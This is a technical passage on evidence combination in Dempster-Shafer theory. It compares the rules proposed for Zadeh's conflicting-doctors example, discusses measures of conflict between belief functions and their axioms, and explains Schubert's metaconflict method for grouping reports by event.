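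In *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, Dezert, Tchamova and Han give another example against Dempster's rule. One doctor puts mass a on condition A and 1 − a on "A or B". The other puts b₁ on "A or B", b₂ on the whole frame and the rest on C. The rule returns the first doctor's masses unchanged, however strongly the second supports C. *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* criticises this kind of behaviour as "dictatorial power". But here, too, the first doctor has ruled out C. If a = 0.6, b₁ = 0.2 and b₂ = 0.1, the second doctor gives C a mass of 0.7, yet the combined belief in C is 0. That belief rises to 0.07/0.37 ≈ 0.19 if the investigator discounts the first doctor's report to a reliability of 0.9.

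The same paper describes an electronic circuit that is supposed to settle the matter physically. The currents through lamps A, B and C are about 32.5, 0 and 3.6 milliamperes with only the first branch on, and 0, 32.5 and 3.6 with only the second on. As shares of the total, these match a version of Zadeh's example with masses of 0.9 and 0.1. With both branches on, a simulation gives shares of about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and Dezert and colleagues conclude that nature does not follow Dempster's rule.

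The circuit adds currents, so it can hardly produce anything but an average. Its shares of current are also poor measures of evidence. They are meant to express belief about which lamp is brightest, but when lamp A carries nine times the current of lamp C, A is certainly the brightest. The two readings also describe different states of the circuit, so combining them means combining reports about different events.

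### Where each repair sends the conflict

Other researchers changed the combination rule instead of the doctors' masses. Most of their repairs keep the products in the first table but reassign the conflicting mass of 0.9999.

| Rule | Destination of the conflicting mass | Result for the two doctors | Associative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | the surviving sets, through normalisation | tumour 1 | yes |
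| Smets | the empty set | empty set 0.9999, tumour 0.0001 | yes |
| Yager | the whole frame | undecided 0.9999, tumour 0.0001 | no |
| Dubois and Prade | the union of the two conflicting propositions | meningitis or concussion 0.9801, meningitis or tumour 0.0099, concussion or tumour 0.0099, tumour 0.0001 | no |
| Proportional redistribution | back to the two conflicting propositions | meningitis 0.4999, concussion 0.4999, tumour 0.0003 | no |
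| Murphy | none, because averaging comes first | meningitis 0.4999, concussion 0.4999, tumour 0.0002 | no |

Smets omits the normalisation, so the conflict remains visible. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) presents this as an answer to Zadeh's example. But to make a decision, Smets converts the masses into probabilities and normalises them, which gives the tumour a probability of 1 again. Martin (2017) points out in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions* that this final step hides the conflict and that the rule is unsuitable when k is high.

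*Yager* treats the conflict as ignorance. Each of the two main diagnoses then has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.9999, but the tumour has a plausibility of 1, so the result no longer reflects the doctors' shared opinion that a tumour is unlikely.

Dubois and Prade's rule preserves that opinion. It assigns a belief of 0.9801 to "meningitis or concussion", so the plausibility of a tumour is only 0.0199, while the other two diagnoses each have a plausibility of 0.99. R Project's *Zadeh Example* reaches the same plausibilities and concludes that the patient must have meningitis or concussion.

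*Proportional redistribution* (PCR5 and PCR6, which coincide for two reports) divides each conflicting product between the two propositions that produced it, in proportion to their masses. The 0.9801 is split equally between its two diagnoses. The tumour receives 1% of each 0.0099, and the other diagnosis receives 99%. Meningitis therefore gets 0.49005 + 0.0098 = 0.4999.

*Murphy* first averages the two reports, which gives meningitis 0.495, concussion 0.495 and the tumour 0.01. Because there are two reports, Dempster's rule then combines this average with itself once, so that agreement can still strengthen a belief. The squares are 0.245, 0.245 and 0.0001, and dividing them by their sum gives the values in the table.

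A rule is associative if an investigator can combine reports one at a time and get the same result in any order. Denœux observes that the alternative rules designed to manage conflict generally lack this property. For example, suppose a third doctor agrees exactly with the first. If Yager's rule combines the first two reports and then adds the third, the belief in meningitis is 0.99 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.99. If it combines the two agreeing reports first and then adds the report of concussion, the belief in meningitis is 0, and 0.98 of the mass is on the whole frame. Dezert and Smarandache avoid this problem by storing the unnormalised products and redistributing the conflict only once, after the last report. The investigator then has to keep more than the current beliefs.

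### Matching the repair to the cause

In 2007 Smets reviewed the large, disorderly collection of combination rules and asked where conflict comes from and whether combination is justified at all. According to Denœux's summary, Smets advised an investigator who meets a large conflict to determine its origin and revise the assumptions accordingly. The repairs then do not compete, because each suits a different mistake in the original assumptions.

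Smets's rule suits an *incomplete frame*, as in the case of the fair-haired burglar. For the rule to suit Zadeh's example, the patient would need to have a fourth condition, and each doctor would need to have reached a diagnosis by eliminating the other conditions on the list. Positive signs of meningitis are not signs of a fourth condition, so adding one to the frame would leave the conflict unchanged.

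The *answers may not be mutually exclusive*. A patient can have both meningitis and concussion, in which case the product of 0.9801 is support for "both", not conflict. Dezert and Smarandache built their theory to allow such overlaps. An ordinary frame can also allow them if it lists "both" as a separate answer and neither doctor's diagnosis rules out the other condition.

If a *source is unreliable* to a known degree, discounting is the direct remedy. If the investigator knows only that at least one of the doctors is reliable, the truth lies in the union of what they said. The *disjunctive rule* assigns every product of masses to the union of the two propositions. It is associative, and Denœux considers it appropriate when conflict results from unreliable sources. Dubois and Prade's rule takes the union only when two propositions contradict each other and otherwise assumes that both sources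 are right. The two rules give the same result for Zadeh's doctors but not for the Baker Street reports. There, both assign 0.32 to "brown or red", but the disjunctive rule leaves the other 0.68 undecided, while Dubois and Prade's rule assigns 0.48 to brown and 0.08 to red. Yager's rule makes a weaker assumption, that a contradiction may mean both sources are wrong.

*Dependence between sources* can also cause conflict. Denœux proposes a "cautious" rule for reliable sources whose evidence overlaps. It counts shared support only once, so two reports of strengths 0.8 and 0.5 for "brown" give 0.8 instead of the 0.9 that Dempster's rule gives. But two contradictory simple support functions have no support in common, so the cautious rule produces the same conflict as Dempster's rule.

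Averaging is correct when only one of the reports applies and nobody knows which. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the example of a question about "Cambridge" that might mean the English city or the one in Massachusetts. If a claim has a probability of 0.3 for one city and 0.8 for the other, and both readings are equally likely, its overall probability is 0.55. The same reasoning justifies the plain average of the doctors' reports. Murphy's second step goes further by treating the average as two independent pieces of evidence.

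It is harder to find a cause that would justify proportional redistribution. Martin lists it among the rules for answers that are not exclusive and reports good results in applications. When the answers are exclusive, however, its shares do not follow from the witnesses' reliabilities. At Baker Street it gives 0.693 to brown and 0.187 to red and leaves 0.12 undecided, whereas conditioning on the witnesses not both being reliable gave 0.706, 0.118 and 0.176. Compared with conditioning, redistribution favours the weaker witness. It also does not increase the undecided mass, even though the contradiction makes it more likely that neither witness is reliable.

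### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Zadeh's example is still a standard test for new methods. *A Novel Method for Pignistic Information Fusion in the View of Z-number* (2025) rejects Dempster's result as unbelievable and argues that the two favoured answers should each receive close to 0.5. Proportional redistribution, Murphy's averaging, and Dempster's rule after modest discounting all pass that test, so it distinguishes between very few methods.

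*Resolving Zadeh's Paradox* (Bychkova, Bychkov and Lytvynchuk, 2025) proposes replacing Dempster-Shafer theory with possibility theory, which gives each proposition a possibility and a necessity between 0 and 1. The possibility of "A or B" is the larger of the two possibilities, and the necessity of A is 1 minus the possibility of not-A. To combine two independent sources, the paper takes the smaller of their possibilities for each answer. It reports a combined possibility of 1 for meningitis, 1 for concussion and 0.01 for the tumour, with all three necessities at 0. This would be a sensible description of the doctors' disagreement.

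The reported values do not follow from the paper's rule. The second doctor gives meningitis a possibility of 0, so the smaller value is 0. The smaller value for concussion is also 0, so the rule gives 0, 0 and 0.01. Since one of the three diagnoses must be fully possible, the usual next step is to divide by the largest value, which raises the tumour to 1 and reproduces Zadeh's result. Taking the *larger* possibility for each diagnosis would give the reported 1, 1 and 0.01, but that assumes only one of the doctors needs to be right. Possibility theory therefore requires the same choice between intersection and union as Dempster-Shafer theory. Bychkova and colleagues also recommend reporting k to the user as a warning, which is good advice under either theory.

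*Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (2026) prefers Yager's rule because Dempster's rule divides by 1 − k, so training a network with it requires an artificial lower limit on that value. The limit does not represent any evidence, and it takes effect only when the conflict is high.

*Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) weights each source by its record in similar past cases. Its combination rule moves towards Dubois and Prade's as conflict grows. On 16 classification datasets, the method had a better average rank than eight other evidence-combination methods. Weighting by past record contributed most to this result, which supports the view that information about reliability matters more than where the conflicting mass goes. Every source in these tests classified the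 same item, so the results do not show how well the method handles reports about different events.

Other recent work defends some uses of Dempster's rule. Tammet and colleagues derive it for two opposed sources from a sampling process that draws again whenever both have decisive evidence, which amounts to the conditioning on hidden reliabilities already described. A similar process for Zadeh's doctors would draw a diagnosis from each report and start again whenever the two differ. It would discard 9,999 of every 10,000 pairs, and in every remaining pair both diagnoses would be a tumour. This result is correct if the doctors' masses are as stated, but it depends entirely on the two masses of 0.01, which hardly anyone could estimate accurately.

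Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Information Fusion on Possibilistic Structure*, classify four existing rules by whether all the sources are reliable or at least one is, and by whether their evidence is distinct or overlaps. The scheme assumes that the sources are answering the same question.

### Reports about two patients

Suppose the doctors examined different patients and a clerk put both reports in one file. The first patient very probably has meningitis and the second very probably has concussion. Both doctors may be reliable, the frame may be complete, and the diagnoses may exclude each other, so none of the causes that justify a repair need be present.

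The correct belief in meningitis for the first patient is still 0.99. The rules of Smets, Yager, and Dubois and Prade reduce it to 0, while proportional redistribution and Murphy's averaging reduce it to about 0.5. Discounting both doctors to 0.9 before applying Dempster's rule gives 0.469, which penalises them even though neither made a mistake. The plain average, 0.495, is the belief that a patient chosen at random from the two has meningitis, not that the first patient does. Martin states that sources must not be combined if they do not describe the same observation.

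As with the two burglaries, a frame of pairs removes the contradiction. If the investigator knows which doctor saw which patient, Dempster's rule gives 0.9801 to "meningitis for the first patient and concussion for the second", and k is 0. The same 0.9801 made up almost all of the conflict in Zadeh's example.

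## What the conflict coefficient does and does not measure

The conflict coefficient k can be close to 1 for reports about two different patients, but also for a set of identical reports. If two sources report on whether a burglar's hair was brown or red, and each gives brown a mass of 0.8 and red 0.2, the contradictory products are 0.8 × 0.2 and 0.2 × 0.8. They sum to k = 0.32, the same value as for the Baker Street witnesses, who contradicted each other.

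With n identical reports of this kind, the only consistent combinations are those in which every report names the same colour. Therefore

k = 1 − 0.8ⁿ − 0.2ⁿ.

If the 0.2 goes to the whole frame instead, each report is a simple support function for brown, and k is 0 for any number of reports.

| Number of reports | k with 0.2 on red | Belief in brown | k with 0.2 on the whole frame | Belief in brown |
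|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.941 | 0 | 0.960 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.9990 | 0 | 0.9997 |
| 10 | 0.89 | above 0.9999 | 0 | above 0.9999 |

The two encodings lead to almost the same beliefs but very different values of k. As before, the 0.2 belongs on the whole frame if the witness may be uninformative, and on red if the witness may be lying. When two witnesses who may be lying agree fully, both saying "brown", k is 0.32. This is the prior probability that exactly one of them is lying, which their agreement rules out. If one says "brown" and the other "red", k rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

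Dempster's rule should not combine copies of the same report, but the reports in the example need not be copies, because independent sources can produce identical reports. Daniel makes this point in *Several Notes on Belief Combination*, replying to an anonymous reviewer who had objected that identical reports must be copies. His example is the weather in Brest on 1 April 1910. One belief comes from the previous day's forecast, another from a postcard and a third from a newspaper photograph. If all three indicate sunshine, their masses may be equal, but the sources are as independent as they would have been if they had disagreed.

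The number of reports also affects k when sources really do contradict each other. Suppose one witness in five says "red", the others say "brown", and each report has strength 0.5. A combination is consistent if all the "brown" witnesses are unreliable or all the "red" ones are. With b witnesses for brown and r for red,

1 − k = 0.5ᵇ + 0.5ʳ − 0.5ᵇ⁺ʳ.

This gives a k of 0.47 for five witnesses, 0.75 for ten and 0.94 for twenty, with the same share of dissenters each time. A fixed threshold for "too much conflict" would therefore accept a small file and reject a large one of the same quality.

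### Contradiction inside a single report

In 2006 Osswald and Martin coined the term *auto-conflict* for the conflict between a mass function and copies of itself. The auto-conflict of order s, written aₛ, is the mass on the empty set after combining s copies without normalisation. For the report with 0.8 on brown and 0.2 on red, a₂ is 0.32 and a₅ is 0.67.

Auto-conflict never falls as copies are added, because intersecting the empty set with another set still gives the empty set. The probability that an answer x is still possible after s copies is pl(x)ˢ, where pl(x) is its plausibility in one copy. If some answer has plausibility 1, every set with mass contains it, so the auto-conflict stays at 0. If every answer has a plausibility below 1, these probabilities all shrink towards 0 and the auto-conflict approaches 1. Even a report with mass 0.99 on brown and 0.01 on red has an auto-conflict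 of 0.63 after a hundred copies.

Some contradictions appear only at higher orders. *Several shades of conflict* (Pichon, Jousselme and Ben Abdallah, 2019) gives the example of an algorithm that estimates a ship's destination by comparing its movements with known routes. The algorithm assigns a mass of 0.6 to {Savona, Genoa, La Spezia}, 0.3 to {Savona, Genoa, Livorno} and 0.1 to {La Spezia, Livorno}. Any two of these sets share a port, so a₂ = 0, but no port is in all three, so a₃ = 6 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.108.

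Daniel (2009), in *New Approach to Conflicts within and between Belief Functions*, separated this *internal conflict* of one report from the conflict between reports. The coefficient k mixes the two. *On the Blackman's Association Problem* demonstrates why this matters for matching observations to targets. In its example, a new observation has a k of 0.5 with the target it belongs to and a lower k with another target, so choosing the target with the smallest k gives the wrong match. This can happen when the observation and the correct target's record both divide their mass equally between two types. If the other target's record puts 0.1 on each type and leaves 0.8 undecided, its k with the observation is only 0.1.

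There are several ways to measure internal conflict. Shafer's measure applies to reports that can be built by combining simple support functions. *Visions of a generalized probability theory (2018)* describes how such a report decomposes uniquely into simple support functions, one for each proposition it supports. Shafer's measure is the conflict among these components. Daniel, in *A Comparison of Plausibility Conflict and of Conflict Based on Amount*, instead uses 1 minus the highest plausibility of any single answer.

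The combined Baker Street report assigns 0.706 to brown and 0.118 to red, and leaves 0.176 undecided. Shafer's method recovers the original strengths, 0.8 for brown and 0.4 for red, which give a conflict of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The auto-conflict of order 2 is 2 × 0.706 × 0.118 = 0.166. Brown has a plausibility of 0.882, so Daniel's measure is 1 − 0.882 = 0.118. The auto-conflict and Daniel's measure are lower than 0.32 because they measure conflict within the normalised report, from which Dempster's rule has already removed the contradictory combinations.

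Smarandache, Martin and Osswald (2011), in *Contradiction measures and specificity degrees of basic belief assignments*, wanted a measure that does not depend on the number of copies. They average the distance between a report and each proposition it supports, weighted by mass, and double the result in their examples. With Jousselme's distance, defined below, 0.8 on brown and 0.2 on red gives 2 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.64. But the measure also counts vagueness as contradiction. On the frame {brown, red}, 0.8 on brown and 0.2 on the whole frame gives 0.45, although that report contains no contradiction.

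### Schubert's defence of a nonzero value

Schubert anticipated the objection about identical reports in 1993. Schubert's example has four simple support functions, of which the first two are identical and contradict the last two, which are also identical. Combining the first with the second and the third with the fourth gives two opposed simple support functions, which everyone expects to conflict. Combining the first with the third and the second with the fourth gives two identical compound reports. The evidence is the same, so a nonzero conflict between the identical reports should be no more surprising than one between the opposed functions.

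Suppose two witnesses support brown with strength 0.8 each and two support red with strength 0.4 each. Combining the witnesses who agree gives brown 0.96 and red 0.64, so the conflict between the two sides is 0.614. Pairing each "brown" witness with a "red" one gives two copies of the combined Baker Street report, and the conflict between these copies is 0.166. The rest of the contradiction was inside the pairs:

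1 − 0.68 × 0.68 × (1 − 0.166) = 0.614.

The argument is correct for the reports it covers, since contradictory witnesses are behind the identical reports. However, Schubert limits it to reports that can be derived from simple support functions. The report with 0.8 on brown and 0.2 on red cannot be derived from witnesses with strengths below 1, because such witnesses would leave some mass on the whole frame. The argument therefore does not cover sources that report probabilities, which produce the highest auto-conflict.

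The conflict coefficient can also be misleading within its range. The value of 0.166 comes from contradictions among the four witnesses, not from disagreement between the two compound reports. If an investigator took this value as a sign of two burglars and separated the compound reports, each group would still contain one witness who reported "brown" and one who reported "red", with a conflict of 0.32 between them. Grouping the witnesses by the colour they reported would leave no conflict within either group.

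*Clustering decomposed belief functions using generalized weights of conflict* (Schubert, 2008) makes this kind of separation possible by decomposing the reports before sorting them. Some reports cannot be reproduced with simple support functions alone, so their decomposition also includes "inverse" functions, which remove support. In 2012 Schubert used a similar decomposition to define the internal conflict of a report as the conflict among its components.

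### Measuring how far reports differ

Liu proposed in 2006 that k should be read together with a second number. A *betting probability*, which Smets uses for decisions, divides the mass on each set equally among its answers:

BetP(x) = Σ m(Y)/|Y|, over all sets Y that contain x.

Liu's pair is then

(k, max |BetP₁(A) − BetP₂(A)|), with the maximum taken over all propositions A.

Two reports conflict only if both numbers are high. The first number, k, is 0.32 for both the identical reports and the Baker Street reports, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. The second number, the difference between betting probabilities, is 0 for the identical reports and 0.67 for Baker Street, where the first witness's betting probability for brown is 0.867 and the anonymous witness's is 0.2.

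Daniel objects that joining two inadequate measures does not capture what conflict is. For example, if one source gives brown 0.95 and red 0.05 and another gives brown 0.6 and red 0.4, Liu's pair is (0.41, 0.35), although both sources favour brown. Daniel's own measure first divides each answer's plausibility by the sum of the plausibilities of all n answers, which gives P(x). The *plausibility conflict* is

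min(k, ½ Σ |P₁(x) − P₂(x)|),

where the sum covers only the answers that one report puts above 1/n and the other below it. It is 0 here because both reports put brown above 1/2. But if the second source's mass on brown slips from 0.51 to 0.49, the measure jumps from 0 to 0.46. That suits a decision between two colours better than an estimate of how strongly two reports disagree.

A more direct approach treats each mass function as a list of numbers and measures the distance between the lists. *Jousselme's distance*, the most widely used, is

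d = √(½ (m₁ − m₂)ᵀ D (m₁ − m₂)), with D(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Under the matrix D, sets that share most of their answers count as close. Identical reports have a distance of 0, and two certain reports of different colours have a distance of 1. A report of total ignorance contradicts no other report, but its distance from a certain report of "brown" is √(1 − 1/n) on a frame with n answers, which is 0.71 with two colours and 0.95 with ten.

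Combining two reports with the same third report can also increase the distance between them. Klein (2018), in *Complementary Lipschitz continuity results for the distribution of intersections or unions*, tested this on 10,000 random triples of simple support functions, using Dempster's rule without normalisation. Jousselme's distance increased in about 14% of them.

Martin tries to remove the problem with ignorance by multiplying the distance by a second factor:

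Conf = (1 − δ) · d.

Here δ measures how much the sets in one report lie inside those in the other. The strict version takes the share of all pairs of sets, one from each report, in which the first set lies inside the second. The light version takes the share of sets in one report that lie inside at least one set in the other. In both versions, δ is the larger of the shares for the two directions. Ignorance now causes no conflict, because every set lies inside the whole frame.

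The light version can miss strong conflict. If one report leaves any mass on the whole frame, every set in the other report lies inside that frame, so δ = 1 and the conflict is 0. This holds even for two witnesses who contradict each other with strengths of 0.999. The strict version gives them a conflict of 0.50, but this rises to 1 if both reports lose their remaining 0.001 of uncommitted mass. Both versions also assign conflict to compatible reports. If one source is certain of "brown or red" and another of "brown or fair", the measure gives 0.82 on a frame of those three colours because neither set contains the other, even though brown fits both.

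### Measuring the consistency of the combined result

Destercke and Burger (2012), in *Revisiting the Notion of Conflicting Belief Functions*, start from ordinary sets, which conflict when they have no elements in common, and extend this idea to mass functions without assuming that the sources are independent. They define the conflict between two reports as the inconsistency of the combined result before normalisation. Consistency can be defined in more than one way, and different definitions give different measures of conflict.

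In the weak sense, inconsistency is the mass on the empty set, so for independent sources this measure is k. In the strong sense, a result is fully consistent only if some answer belongs to every set with mass. The *strong conflict* is therefore

1 − max pl₁₂(x),

where pl₁₂(x) is the plausibility of x after combination without normalisation. Klein points out what k misses. Two combinations can put the same mass on the empty set, while the remaining mass supports a single proposition in one case and two incompatible propositions in the other. They have the same k, but the strong conflict can be higher in the second case.

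Pichon and colleagues define a series of measures between these two senses. The conflict of order n is the auto-conflict aₙ of the combined but unnormalised report. Order 1 is k. Order 2 amounts to using each report twice, so for the Baker Street witnesses it is 0.614, the same as the conflict among the four witnesses in Schubert's argument. Because these measures are auto-conflicts, they cannot fall as n increases.

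The ship example shows how much the choice of order can matter. A human operator rules out Genoa and gives 0.7 to {Savona, La Spezia, Livorno} and 0.3 to {Savona, Livorno}. Every set from the operator shares a port with every set from the algorithm, so k = 0, but the conflict is 0.06 at order 2 and 0.39 at order 5. Pichon and colleagues note that an investigator who relied on the highest order might decide not to combine the reports, while one who relied on k would combine them and choose Savona. The strong conflict is only 0.10, because Savona still has a plausibility of 0.90. The value of 0.39 seems exaggerated, since it is the conflict that five independent copies of each report would produce, and there is only one of each.

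Pichon and colleagues found that the rank correlation between k and the strong conflict in 5,000 random pairs of reports fell from 0.85 on a frame with two answers to 0.56 on one with seven. So k is a reasonable substitute for the strong conflict only on a small frame.

Daniel and Kratochvíl (2021) argue in *Hidden Conflicts of Belief Functions* that k = 0 does not guarantee agreement. Suppose one report on hair colour gives 0.6 to "brown or red" and 0.4 to "brown or fair", while another is certain of "red or fair". Both sets in the first report overlap the set in the second, so k = 0. Yet brown is the most plausible colour in the first report and is excluded by the second. Using each report twice produces a conflict of 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, which they call a *hidden conflict*. The two sources would bet on different colours. But the first assigned no belief to brown alone, and both can be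 right if the hair is red or fair, so one may reasonably call this a difference in preference rather than a contradiction.

### The axioms and the test pairs

Destercke and Burger propose five requirements for a conflict measure, which Pichon and colleagues set out as follows:

- *Extreme values*: conflict is 0 exactly when the reports are fully compatible in the chosen sense, and 1 exactly when no set in one report shares an answer with any set in the other.
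- *Symmetry*: the order of the reports makes no difference.
- *Imprecision*: making a report vaguer never increases conflict.
- *Ignorance*: a totally ignorant source adds no conflict beyond the other report's internal inconsistency.
- *Refinement*: splitting an answer into finer ones, without changing what the reports say, leaves conflict unchanged.

Martin also requires symmetry and values between 0 and 1, which all the measures here satisfy. Two further axioms cause more disagreement. *Identity* requires identical reports to have no conflict, and *inclusion* requires conflict to be 0 exactly when one report is included in the other.

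| Measure | Extreme values | Imprecision | Ignorance | Refinement | Identity | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k, strong conflict, conflict of order N | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Jousselme's distance | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Liu's pair, if both numbers must be high | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Plausibility conflict | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Inclusion and distance | no | no | yes | no | yes | light version only |

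No measure can satisfy every column. Two reports that each give brown 0.8 and red 0.2 are not fully compatible under Destercke and Burger's definitions, because "brown" in one contradicts "red" in the other. The first axiom therefore requires a positive conflict, while identity requires 0. Daniel calls Martin's inclusion axiom ad hoc or incorrectly presented, and the strict version supports this complaint. A report with mass on both brown and red is not strictly included in itself, so inclusion requires a positive conflict between two copies, which again contradicts identity. *Analysis of information inconsistency in belief function theory. Part I* (Lepskiy, 2021) surveys several competing sets of axioms. *Measures of conflict, basic axioms and their application to the clusterization* (Bronevich and Lepskiy, 2022) develops axioms for conflict within a belief function.

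The next table compares the measures on specific cases. The identical reports each give brown 0.8 and red 0.2, the firm report gives brown 1, and the flat contradiction pairs a report that gives brown 1 with one that gives red 1. These three pairs use the frame {brown, red}. The last column adds the Baker Street witnesses, whose frame also contains "other".

| Measure | Identical probabilities | Firm report and ignorance | Flat contradiction | Baker Street |
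|---|---|---|---|---|
| k | 0.32 | 0 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Strong conflict | 0.36 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Conflict of order 2 | 0.59 | 0 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Jousselme's distance | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Liu's pair | 0.32 and 0 | 0 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 | 0.32 and 0.67 |
| Plausibility conflict | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Inclusion and distance, strict | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Inclusion and distance, light | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

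Every measure handles the flat contradiction, so that case alone is a weak test. The consistency-based measures satisfy most of the axioms but barely distinguish the identical reports from the contradictory Baker Street witnesses. Jousselme's distance distinguishes them, but it gives a higher value to ignorance than to a real contradiction. Liu's pair, the plausibility conflict, and the strict combination of inclusion and distance all give sensible results in all four columns, despite the weaknesses already described.

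The coefficient k is the right measure of how much of the joint probability Dempster's rule will discard. But a measure of whether two sources disagree should probably be zero when their reports are identical, because identical reports give no reason to think the sources saw different things.

### Keeping conflict usable as an alarm

Smets kept the conflict on the empty set partly as a warning that something had gone wrong. With many reports, k is close to 1 whether or not anything is wrong, and the warning loses its value. Lefèvre and Elouedi (2013), in *How to preserve the conflict as an alarm in the combination*, propose a rule that mixes the unnormalised and normalised results:

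m(A) = D · m_unnormalised(A) + (1 − D) · m_Dempster(A),

where D is the largest Jousselme distance between any two of the reports. Dempster's rule leaves nothing on the empty set, so the alarm value is simply D · k. It is 0 when all the reports are identical and equals k when the most distant pair is completely opposed.

In their first test, five similar reports favour the first of three answers, with masses between 0.50 and 0.60. The conflict k is 0.9317, but the largest distance between reports is only 0.12, so the alarm, which is the product of the two, is 0.1118. When a sixth report rules out the first answer, k rises only to 0.9911, while the alarm increases fivefold to 0.5628. In simulations with 10, 20 and 30 random reports, k averaged at least 0.5 even when the reports were nearly alike, while the average alarm rose from about 0 to 0.8 as the largest distance grew.

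Because the method uses Jousselme's distance, it has the same problem with ignorance. If the sixth source puts all its mass on the whole frame, k stays at 0.9317, but the largest distance rises to 0.627 and the alarm to 0.58, slightly higher than for the source that disagreed. Lefèvre and Elouedi allow other measures of dissimilarity, and one that ignores uninformative sources would avoid this false alarm.

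Even when the alarm reflects a real disagreement, it does not identify the cause. Lefèvre and Elouedi point out that the source that disagrees may be a faulty sensor, or the only sensor with a clear view of a target that an obstacle hides from the others. In another test, they combined 20 reports from two sets, with identical reports within each set. The alarm reached its maximum as soon as one report came from the second set, and stayed there as more did. It is therefore the same for one stray report among 20 as for two groups of ten, the split one might expect if the sensors had been watching two targets.

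## Grouping reports by minimising conflict

The conflict coefficient for all the reports together can be the same for one stray report as for two conflicting sets of ten, so it doesn't show how to group them. In 1993, Schubert proposed comparing possible groupings instead. The investigator divides the reports into groups, treats each group as concerning one event, and calculates the conflict coefficient within each. The investigator never combines reports from different groups, so a contradiction between two reports counts against a grouping only if it puts them in the same group. The method selects the grouping with the least overall conflict.

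The idea of treating conflict as a distance between reports was about ten years old by 1993. In *Evidential Reasoning*, Lowrance and Garvey (1983) argued that machines with several limited sensors often receive information that is too uncertain for logic and lacks the statistics that ordinary probability needs. Schubert also credits the distance idea to a 1986 doctoral thesis by S. A. Lesh at Duke University. The 1993 proposal added a single score for a whole grouping, which also accounts for prior opinion about the number of events.

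### Conflict inside a group

Putting reports in one group assumes that they all concern the same event. Two reports can contradict that assumption in their action parts, as when one witness describes a brown-haired burglar and another a red-haired one. They can also contradict it in their event parts, as when one report says "brown-haired, at number One" and another says "brown-haired, at number Two". These agree about the hair but cannot both describe a single burglary. If the reports have strengths of 0.8 and 0.5, their conflict is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

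Including the event parts therefore reveals a mistake even when the descriptions agree, but only if the witnesses specify those parts. If the second witness had said only "at Baker Street", the conflict would be 0.

Schubert notes in *Cluster-based Specification Techniques in Dempster-Shafer Theory* that the silent sensors and impossible speeds mentioned earlier provide this kind of conflict for submarine sightings. If two reports instead name the same single event, the investigator can combine them beforehand and treat the result as one report, so that no later step separates them.

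### The metaconflict function

Suppose a grouping has r groups, with conflicts c₁, c₂, …, cᵣ. Schubert treats each of these numbers as a report about the grouping itself. The frame for these new reports has only two answers, "the grouping is adequate" and "the grouping is not adequate". Group i contributes the simple support function

mᵢ(not adequate) = cᵢ, mᵢ(Θ) = 1 − cᵢ.

The justification is that evidence against one group is evidence against the whole grouping. A conflict of 1 in any group means that the grouping is impossible. A conflict of 0 is not evidence for or against the grouping, because reports about different events may happen to be compatible.

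The prior on the number of events provides one more report. Let pⱼ be the prior mass on there being exactly j events. A grouping with r groups assumes r events, which contradicts the mass on every other number. The *domain conflict* is therefore

c₀ = Σ pⱼ, over all j other than r.

For example, if the prior is 0.6 for one burglary and 0.4 for two, c₀ is 0.4 for a single group, 0.6 for two groups and 1 for three or more. The last simple support function assigns c₀ to "not adequate" and 1 − c₀ to Θ.

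Dempster's rule then combines all r + 1 reports. They all support the same proposition, so they do not conflict with each other and there is nothing to normalise. The only product that leaves the question open takes Θ from every report:

m(Θ) = (1 − c₀)(1 − c₁)…(1 − cᵣ).

All the remaining mass supports "not adequate". This is the *metaconflict* of the grouping:

Mcf = 1 − (1 − c₀)(1 − c₁)…(1 − cᵣ).

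Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The quantity −log(1 − Mcf) equals the sum of the groups' weights of conflict plus −log(1 − c₀), so the grouping that minimises metaconflict also minimises this sum.

The investigator does not know which witnesses are reliable. Before they compare the reports, 1 − cᵢ is the probability that the reliable witnesses in group i do not contradict one another. No report belongs to two groups, so if the reports are independent, the product of these terms is the probability that no group contains a contradiction between reliable witnesses.

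*Practical Uses of Belief Functions* (Smets, 1999) describes the same idea but adds the conflicts together. In its example, a machine has failed and four sensors indicate which component is broken. The first two sensors point to component 1 with strengths of 0.7 and 0.8, and the other two point to component 2 with strengths of 0.6 and 0.9. Putting all four sensors in one group gives a conflict of 0.90. Grouping the sensors that agree removes the conflict, which suggests both components are broken.

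Adding the groups' conflicts identifies the best grouping here but misranks some of the others. Pairing the first sensor with the third and the second with the fourth gives conflicts of 0.42 and 0.72. These add up to 1.14, more than the 0.90 for the undivided group, even though splitting a group cannot create a contradiction. Multiplication gives 1 − (1 − 0.42)(1 − 0.72) = 0.84, which is correctly below 0.90.

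Ayoun and Smets (2001) used conflict in an example to determine how many submarines there were and which one each sensor had detected. Ristic and Smets (2006) matched identity reports to targets using a cost function based on the plausibility of the whole assignment, which is directly related to the conflict.

### Why no grouping is ever believed

None of the r + 1 reports supports "adequate", so every grouping has belief 0 and plausibility 1 − Mcf. Even a metaconflict of 0 means only that nothing counts against the grouping. If six witnesses say "brown-haired" and none of them specifies a shop, putting all six reports in one group creates no internal conflict, whether the witnesses saw one burglar or six.

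Minimising the metaconflict finds the grouping with the least evidence against it, though that evidence may still be strong. Evidence that reports belong together has to come from another source. Schubert later added such evidence, for example communication between two sighted objects, in *Clustering belief functions based on attracting and conflicting metalevel evidence*.

### Four witnesses at Baker Street

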